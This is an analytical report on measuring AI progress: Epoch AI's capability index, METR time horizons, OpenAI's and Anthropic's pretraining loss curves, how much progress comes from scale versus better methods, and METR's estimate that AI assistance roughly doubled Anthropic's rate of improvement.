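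WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI's explanation is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, while recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other kinds of work. There may also be too little data, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models and a real change could be hard to detect.

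If Epoch AI's explanation is right, it limits what the other three measures can show. Those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and reward. WeirdML also involves programming, but changing the working conditions may have been enough to remove the speed-up there. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

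### How long a task can a model complete?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure. METR wrote 228 software tasks, each with a program that checks the result. Software engineers made timed attempts, typically about four per task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few usable times and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times, and METR fitted a falling S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of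 human time. For example, if a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, the curve passes through 50% at one hour, because one hour is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours, which puts it midway between them on a logarithmic scale.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it has more recently doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. METR's older estimates for individual models also show faster growth. The time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 22 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, doubling every nine months. It then doubled every four months to reach 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, though this last estimate is very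 rough, with an interval from under 2 hours to about 20 hours.

The growth rate has held up better than the individual estimates. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a revised set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the earlier intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, which would make those tasks appear shorter than they are and could make the doubling time itself wrong.

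Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they reanalysed the results of 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

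If anything, this makes the speed-up look larger. The slow growth from GPT-4 to o1-preview was in the flat range, where a small gain in ability lengthens the time horizon a lot. Most of the fast growth since then has been in the range where each doubling of the time horizon requires a larger gain in ability.

The time horizon also helps to interpret the ECI. Among models that had both measures, Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Converted to ECI points, their formula implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. At 14 points a year, it would double about every four months, which matches METR's estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but both measures rise over time and both include a lot of programming, so they would probably correlate strongly even if they measured somewhat different abilities.

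### Two companies, two speed-ups

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, at different times. Epoch AI's scores fit that description. OpenAI's top score rose only 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then about 16 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

Anthropic's rate of improvement rose about a year later. Its models gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 22 points a year, or 18 if the comparison ends with the cheaper Claude Opus 5 in July. These rates are rough because each is based on only two models.

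Anthropic's own capability index shows a similar trend. METR examined it during an assessment at the company and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI's help with research had probably caused much of the increase, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

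The timing doesn't fit easily with a simple account in which more computing power steadily produces more capability. The industry's supply of chips grew throughout this period, and smooth growth would not by itself produce two speed-ups a year apart. Each company probably changed how it trained its models, although that change may have been to use far more compute for reinforcement learning. The industry-wide line doesn't show these separate speed-ups because it tracks whichever company is ahead. OpenAI set most of the records after its own speed-up, while much of Anthropic's faster progress went into catching up.

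### What is a point worth?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every chart of AI progress has the same basic flaw. No scale of AI capability has a unit that represents the same difference everywhere on the scale, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a unit, Lewis argues, nobody can properly say that a model was a big leap or that progress is exponential.

For example, the time horizon grew from 22 minutes for o1-preview to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This growth accelerates when measured in minutes but is steady when measured in doublings, and the data can't show which measure corresponds to equal steps in ability.

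The ECI only partly avoids this problem. Its numbers of 130 and 150 are arbitrary but harmless, because Epoch AI could have chosen 0 and 1 and the predicted test scores would be the same. The S-curve assumption matters more. It makes a point worth a fixed change in log-odds on any given benchmark, so going from 50% to 73% counts the same as going from 73% to 88%. That is a reasonable convention, but someone who cared about reliability could value the second step more. And since each benchmark has its own slope, a scale with its upper end stretched out could fit the scores almost as well if the hard benchmarks had shallower slopes. Benchmarks that cover overlapping ranges limit this stretching but don't rule it out.

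Lewis's objection is strongest against precise statements, such as that progress is 2.3 times as fast as before. It is much weaker against the order of the models. Claude Fable 5 is better than GPT-4 on any sensible scale, and records have come far more often since 2024 than in the year after GPT-4. The more worrying consequence for the scale claim is that nobody knows what score would count as AGI. We can't use a trend of 14 points a year to predict when AGI will arrive if the required score could be 180 or 300, or if no score on these tests would be enough.

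Epoch AI says an ECI score on its own is "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected results on particular benchmarks. The curves make scores easier to understand, but they also make the meaning of a score depend on which benchmarks are in the index.

### Which abilities the index can miss

A benchmark on which every model scores zero has almost no effect on the ECI. All the models fall on the flat part of its S-curve, so the benchmark gets a high difficulty but can't separate one model from another. Test designers also have little reason to publish such a benchmark. The index therefore mostly measures tasks that at least some models can partly do. If today's methods could never produce some ability that AGI needs, the ECI could keep rising by 14 points a year without reflecting that limit.

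Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest, hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet and most of the results lie on the flat part of the curve.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it across the board, and that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of real work. Companies specialise even without deliberate tuning. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Lee's separate scores for GPT-6 Astra were 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is about five months of progress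 at the current rate, and both subjects have answers that a computer can check.

The single score still reflects something real, because it predicts results on dozens of tests better than it could if abilities in different subjects were unrelated. Some of that success is to be expected, though, since newer models are better at nearly everything, and any two abilities that both improve over time will look related.

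Models look less impressive on work that depends on judgement. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on work with checkable answers. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when Hong gave six models real tasks from the institute. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

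## Companies' own records of prediction error

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published how well successive generations of their models predict unseen text. The record covers much larger models than the controlled experiments did. It supports the premise that more compute and data keep lowering loss, since OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026 after almost three years of little change. It gives weaker support to the premise that lower loss brings general capability. OpenAI's models became far more capable while their loss was nearly flat, and the ECI did not rise faster when the loss began to fall.

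### OpenAI's figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. Base models have finished pretraining but have had no RL. The losses were all measured on the same test text, a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss. The table's third column converts the loss into perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

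| Model | Loss | Equally likely tokens | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Models of 2026 | below 0.8 | 2.2 or fewer | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
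| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

These small differences multiply from token to token. Over a typical stretch of ten tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the actual code about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it. Pachocki reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about this level, solutions to mathematics problems that had long been open appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

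The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The models also differed in many ways besides their loss, including how much RL they received. Pachocki makes one forecast, for the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know which abilities to expect there, so almost any impressive new result would fit it.

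### Prediction as compression

Pachocki argues for watching the loss because he thinks modern AI is simpler than it appears. Developers use many techniques, but in his view most of them make use of intelligence that comes from one process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that prediction and compression are equivalent. If a model gives the next token a probability of one half, a program can store that token in one bit. A probability of one quarter takes two bits, and in general a probability of *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. The average loss therefore gives the average storage needed per token. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up about 180 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's loss and about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76. To make the file 43 kilobytes smaller, a model has to find regularities that GPT-3.5 missed, such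 as what a function must return given how the rest of the program uses it.

This is close to Gwern's 2020 argument and has the same gap. A saved bit counts equally whether it comes from understanding a program's logic or from guessing how a particular team names its variables. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proved that perplexity can be a poor basis for choosing between transformers. An average over many tokens can hide an error in the one that matters, such as a minus sign in a long calculation. Compression is a good reason to expect a model with much lower loss to know more, but it doesn't show that the model will be better at any given task.

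### Seven times faster than what?

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits his data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the newest point, an internal OpenAI model. Other fits give a speed-up of between four and ten times.

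If the new rate continued, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the range in Pachocki's forecast in about five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

But the old rate is an average of a sharp drop and a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but differed little from it, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. The drop to GPT-4 happened at about 0.08 a year if GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, or about 0.27 a year if it dates from the launch of ChatGPT that November. The 2026 rate lies between those two figures, so it is fast compared with the plateau but not compared with OpenAI's previous big step.

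Under the scaling laws, steady growth in compute should lower loss by a little less each year, so the three flat years need explaining as much as the sharp fall that followed.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall again

One explanation is that OpenAI had trouble making its base models bigger and then solved it. The pseudonymous commenter gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for omitting it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before Spud while its supply of chips kept growing, so it had spare computing power to use once pretraining worked again. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are about five or six months apart. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months,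 so OpenAI had time for several overlapping runs of increasing size.

A rough calculation supports this. In Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, but going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take about 5 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, about 13 times if it is 0.5, and about 40 times if it is 0.6. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-4 to the autumn of 2026 would have multiplied compute by 130 to 280. The formula comes from experiments on different text, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, ordinary scaling since GPT-4 could have produced a fall this large. The fall is unusual because most of it came in less than a year.

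GPT-4.5 also supports this view. OpenAI trained it with an estimated ten times the compute of GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. So loss did fall when OpenAI trained a much larger model. The company then returned to smaller models and focused on RL, and the loss of its next few models was again close to GPT-4's.

Better methods probably contributed too. Brockman, describing Spud, credits research as well as size. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee, Tenobrus, who thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the falling loss is partly evidence of algorithmic progress, and weaker evidence of what compute alone can do.

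Some of those methods may have come from AI. METR thought AI had probably sped up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's researchers have similar tools. But Pachocki expects the big effect later. He writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think AI caused the drop in 2026.

### Could the fall be an artefact?

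Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, which makes each value less precise. But OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the values together and would be unlikely to make them fall from one model to the next.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also distort the figures. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 900 in total. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.947. A small change in the tokenizer could therefore hide two years of progress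 at the old rate. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* proposes converting all scores to a common tokenizer to avoid this. But a change in 2024 can't explain a fall in 2026. It could only have hidden some progress during the plateau, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

Ord's more serious objection is to the choice of test text. Recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they may have become better at predicting code without improving as much elsewhere. Raschka gives deciding how much code to include in training as an example of the "boring" work behind pretraining gains. The same problem affects any comparison of models by their loss on one fixed text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ruled out such a comparison because the models had trained on different data, and used question-answering tests instead.

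Some evidence from other companies' models makes the objection less worrying. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how well the base versions of 19 reasoning models predict web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of scores were strongly correlated. This suggests that a model that predicts code better usually predicts other text better too, though it doesn't rule out a special emphasis on code at OpenAI.

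### What would settle it

The most useful missing number is each model's training compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute in place of dates. If all 13 models lay near one smooth curve, OpenAI's loss would have fallen in 2026 mainly because it trained bigger models. If the newest models lay well below the curve set by the older ones, better methods or data must have helped. OpenAI could separate the effects of methods and data by training small models with its 2023 and 2026 methods on the same data.

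Publishing losses on ordinary prose, measured per character and with margins of error, would test whether the fall in loss is an artefact. AI's contribution is harder to isolate, because OpenAI would have to show which improvements its AI systems found and how long researchers would have taken to find them without AI. Later results will also help, since the fall should slow once OpenAI has used its spare computing power if the company was catching up, but continue or get steeper if AI is speeding up the research.

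### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve, with an accompanying article by Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is the company's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. In an update to its analysis, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This is perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so a lower loss at one doesn't mean that its model is better.

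Anthropic's curve makes the catching-up explanation more likely. A cause that affected the whole industry, such as AI help with research, should have produced a similar break at both companies. A problem specific to OpenAI would produce the contrast that METR describes. The slight speed-up at Anthropic could still reflect a shared cause with a smaller effect.

Both curves also count against the idea, common in 2025, that pretraining has stopped working. However, neither company published the compute behind its curve, so outsiders can see that loss is still falling but not how much compute each reduction took. The claim that scale is enough to reach AGI depends on both.

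Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that loss doesn't depend on RL at all. Large-scale RL brought big gains in capability, including on the ECI, with almost no change in loss. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's faster progress on the ECI since late 2025 may be the same RL speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later.

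His point matters for policy because Pachocki published his figures as part of a proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of RL instead.

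### Equal loss, 22 points apart

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of capability rising without a fall in loss. According to Lorica, both models had about the same loss after pretraining, yet GPT-4o scores 127 on the ECI and o3 scores 149. That gap is slightly wider than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and equals about a year and a half of progress at the current pace.

A loss test misses the difference because the model must give a probability for the next token immediately, without thinking first. If the text is "47 × 86 =", it has to find 4,042 in one step. A reasoning model can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add them. Each step is easy to predict once the previous one is written. RL trains a model to produce such steps, check them and try again after a mistake, but these skills don't help it predict the next token of somebody else's code.

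Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL, but the exact share is hard to determine because o3 also uses more computation per answer. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, more computation per answer and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months.

GPT-4o and o3 are a problem for anyone who equates scale with pretraining, because a chart of loss would have shown almost no progress from one to the other. A broader version of the scale claim is consistent with this, since RL and longer answers also use compute, but researchers had to work out how to turn that compute into better reasoning. Loss may still matter, since Pachocki places the start of useful step-by-step reasoning at GPT-4's level of loss, and RL may have had little to build on before models reached it.

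### A break in loss but not in capability

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss fell much faster, but progress on the ECI didn't speed up, as it should have if lower loss brings capability. OpenAI's best score rose from 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in the autumn, which is close to the usual 14 points a year. METR's capability index, the MCI, shows no break in trend either.

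Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered in a research note of 5 December. They think test scores depend both on how well the base model predicts, which the loss measures, and on how much the model gains from producing more output tokens, as when it reasons at length before answering. Both abilities raise scores on the ECI and the MCI because these let models use output tokens flexibly. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

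In an example with invented numbers, better use of output tokens adds 12 points to the ECI in 2025 and better prediction adds 2. In 2026, they add 4 and 10. The ECI rises 14 points in both years, although the loss falls much faster in 2026.

This explains GPT-4o and o3 well, but it explains 2026 only if gains from longer reasoning happened to slow down just as gains from pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount. That could happen if researchers and chips moved from reasoning to pretraining, but the note presents its explanation only as a hypothesis. METR could test it by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should have stayed fairly flat during the plateau and risen faster from early 2026.

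The ECI may also be unable to show a change so soon. Fewer than ten months had passed since the break, few models set records in that time, and the newest scores have margins of error of several points. A point on the ECI also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. Solving famous open problems in mathematics may be a bigger advance than the last ten points reflect, because few of the index's tests are hard enough to measure it.

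Ivanov's 19 models give the best available estimate of how much loss matters. Their weights are public, so he could measure every base model's loss himself. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss.

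The other half is consistent with the premise that lower loss brings capability, at least on the kinds of task the ECI covers. But the sample is small, at 19 models over 18 months, and Ivanov isn't sure the result holds for the leading closed models. Release date also reflects everything that changed over time, including RL, longer reasoning and tuning for benchmarks, so his formula can't separate the effects of added compute and new methods within the first half.

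## How much of the progress came from scale

Most estimates attribute about half or more of the improvement in language models to larger training runs, and the rest to better methods. This split is less meaningful than it seems, because the most valuable methods save far more compute in large models than in small ones. AI also now seems to be speeding up the search for better methods at Anthropic, which complicates the split further.

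### Effective compute

Researchers measure a new method by how much less compute it needs than an old one to get the same result. If the old method needs 100 days on a set of chips to reach a given loss and the new one needs 25, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Multiplying physical compute by this gain gives effective compute, the amount the old method would need to get the same result.

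Suppose a developer's largest training run grows fivefold in a year while its methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold (5 × 3). Because the gains multiply, researchers usually use logarithms to work out each one's share. Log 5 divided by log 15 is 0.59, so scale accounts for 59% of the growth and methods for 41%.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how fast pretraining algorithms improved. The team, mostly from Epoch AI, collected scores for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting text from Wikipedia or Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text. They modified the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token counted for more every year, then found the yearly increase that best fitted the scores. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4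 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is usually rounded to eight months, which means that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 a year.

At this rate, methods would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion times. The growth in training compute accounts for 58% of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

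Another calculation in the same work attributed more of the progress to scale. It used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, extra parameters account for 57% of the improvement, extra data for 36% and better methods for 7%. Between a 2012 neural network and a 2016 LSTM, methods account for 41%. Across all the comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale.

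The team acknowledged that compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically, and that the formula can't distinguish cleaner data from better use of the same data. They also acknowledged that they didn't directly observe an efficiency gain as large as 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, anywhere in the dataset.

In its work on stitching benchmarks together, Epoch AI estimated a faster rate, with the training compute needed for a given capability falling about sixfold a year. It used the capability scores and approximate training compute of frontier models to estimate how much of the rise in capability came from extra compute and how much from better software.

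The two rates differ partly because they measure different things. The rate of 2.8 covers only pretraining and is based on how well models predict text. The rate of 6 can include anything that raises test scores without more training compute, such as better RL, tuning for the tests or longer answers. It also depends on compute estimates that are poor for many recent models.

The table shows how much the choice matters. The last row uses the slower compute growth of most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4.

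| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (largest runs) | 2.8× (Ho and colleagues) | 14× | 61% |
| 5× (largest runs) | 6× (Epoch AI) | 30× | 47% |
| 1.6× (most leading models after GPT-4) | 6× (Epoch AI) | 10× | 21% |

Scale's estimated share of the progress depends even more on which models we follow than on which efficiency estimate we use. We can attribute about half of the progress to scale if we follow the largest training runs, or a fifth if we follow the best models.

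### Most of the gain appears only in large models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

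The team then added published estimates for changes it hadn't tested: better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The total came to about 76, almost 300 times too small.

Scale accounted for most of the missing gain. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. If the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the early transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Chinchilla did multiplies efficiency by another 3.7, and all other changes together multiply it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold,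 or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla split, supply 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms.

By contrast, Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with a factor of only 7.2. They assumed that it lowers loss by the same proportion at every size, so their formula could capture little of any advantage that grows with size.

The figure of 352 is far from certain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, training it takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of about 100,000. A small error in either slope would change the result a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap. The result has some outside support,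 because an earlier experiment on speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

### Why there may be no correct split

If a method's value depends on scale, how much credit the method and scale each get depends on which change comes first. Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 10 in a small run and by 100 in a run a thousand times as large. A developer who adopts the method and makes the run a thousand times larger gets 100,000 times the effective compute.

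If the developer scales up first, scale brings three orders of magnitude and the new method then brings two, so scale is credited with 60% of the gain. If the developer adopts the new method first, the method brings only one order of magnitude and scaling it up brings the other four, so scale is credited with 80%. Shapley values average the two to give 70%, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't reveal a true share, because part of the gain required both changes.

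The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithms but are trained with more compute each year. Compared with an LSTM, these models become 63% more efficient every year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Rapid "algorithmic progress" in historical data may therefore come from an old invention that gives larger efficiency gains as training runs grow.

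*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the problem in a formula. The usual account multiplies the quality of the methods, A, by training compute, T:

capability = A × T

An extreme alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Under this formula, better methods help only when there is enough compute to use them. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. Doubling A leaves it at 100, while doubling T raises it to 400. Real methods lie somewhere between the two formulas, but anyone who assumes the simple one will credit methods with gains that more compute made possible.

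### How much came from longer answers?

These accounts include the compute used in training but not the compute used to answer questions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth up to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but each answer then required much more compute. Part of the reduction in training compute therefore came from developers shifting compute from training to answering questions.

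There is some evidence that much of the progress came from longer answers. Toby Ord reads OpenAI's results as showing that 100 times as much thinking has the same effect as 10,000 times as much RL. Epoch AI also found a sudden jump when reasoning models appeared, which fits this explanation because a developer can switch from immediate answers to long ones only once.

But the same analysis found that progress stayed two to three times as fast after the jump. Longer answers could sustain that pace only if they kept getting longer or models kept getting better at using the extra length. The ECI also suggests that giving more time to a model that already reasons helps much less than teaching a model to reason. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation per answer, scored only 3 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5, while o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o.

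A cleaner test would have the same model write both short and long answers, before and after RL. Suppose that before RL it solves 30% of problems with short answers and 35% with long ones, and that after RL it solves 40% and 70%. Longer answers then add 5 points before RL and 30 points after. Most of the total 40-point gain requires both RL and longer answers, so no single share of it can be credited to length here either. Epoch AI's records can't replace this test, because heavier RL and longer answers arrived at about the same time.

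### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR studied the same question from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment except free use of the company's models. They saw data on pretraining, RL and training compute, as well as test scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves.

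Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

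The increase could also be a single jump followed by a smaller change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule one out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. The difference matters because a jump might come simply from training a larger model, while a lasting change of pace needs a continuing cause.

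METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. But steady growth in Anthropic's training compute could still account for much of the progress both before and after the speed-up.

METR estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

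### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the estimate implies. If effective compute grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale while physical compute grows at its old pace, better methods have to supply the whole increase, and Cotra estimates that they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

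Epoch AI's figures lead to a similar result. Compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. At twice that pace, it would grow 900-fold (30 × 30) in a year. If compute still grew fivefold, better methods would have to raise efficiency 180-fold instead of sixfold, which is 2.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A 180-fold gain in one year would be extraordinary. It may have happened, but a point on the index may also no longer represent the same multiple of effective compute, or longer answers may have supplied some of the gain.

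Discovering new methods also takes compute. In Cotra's simple model, research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so discovering methods two or three times as fast with the same experimental compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

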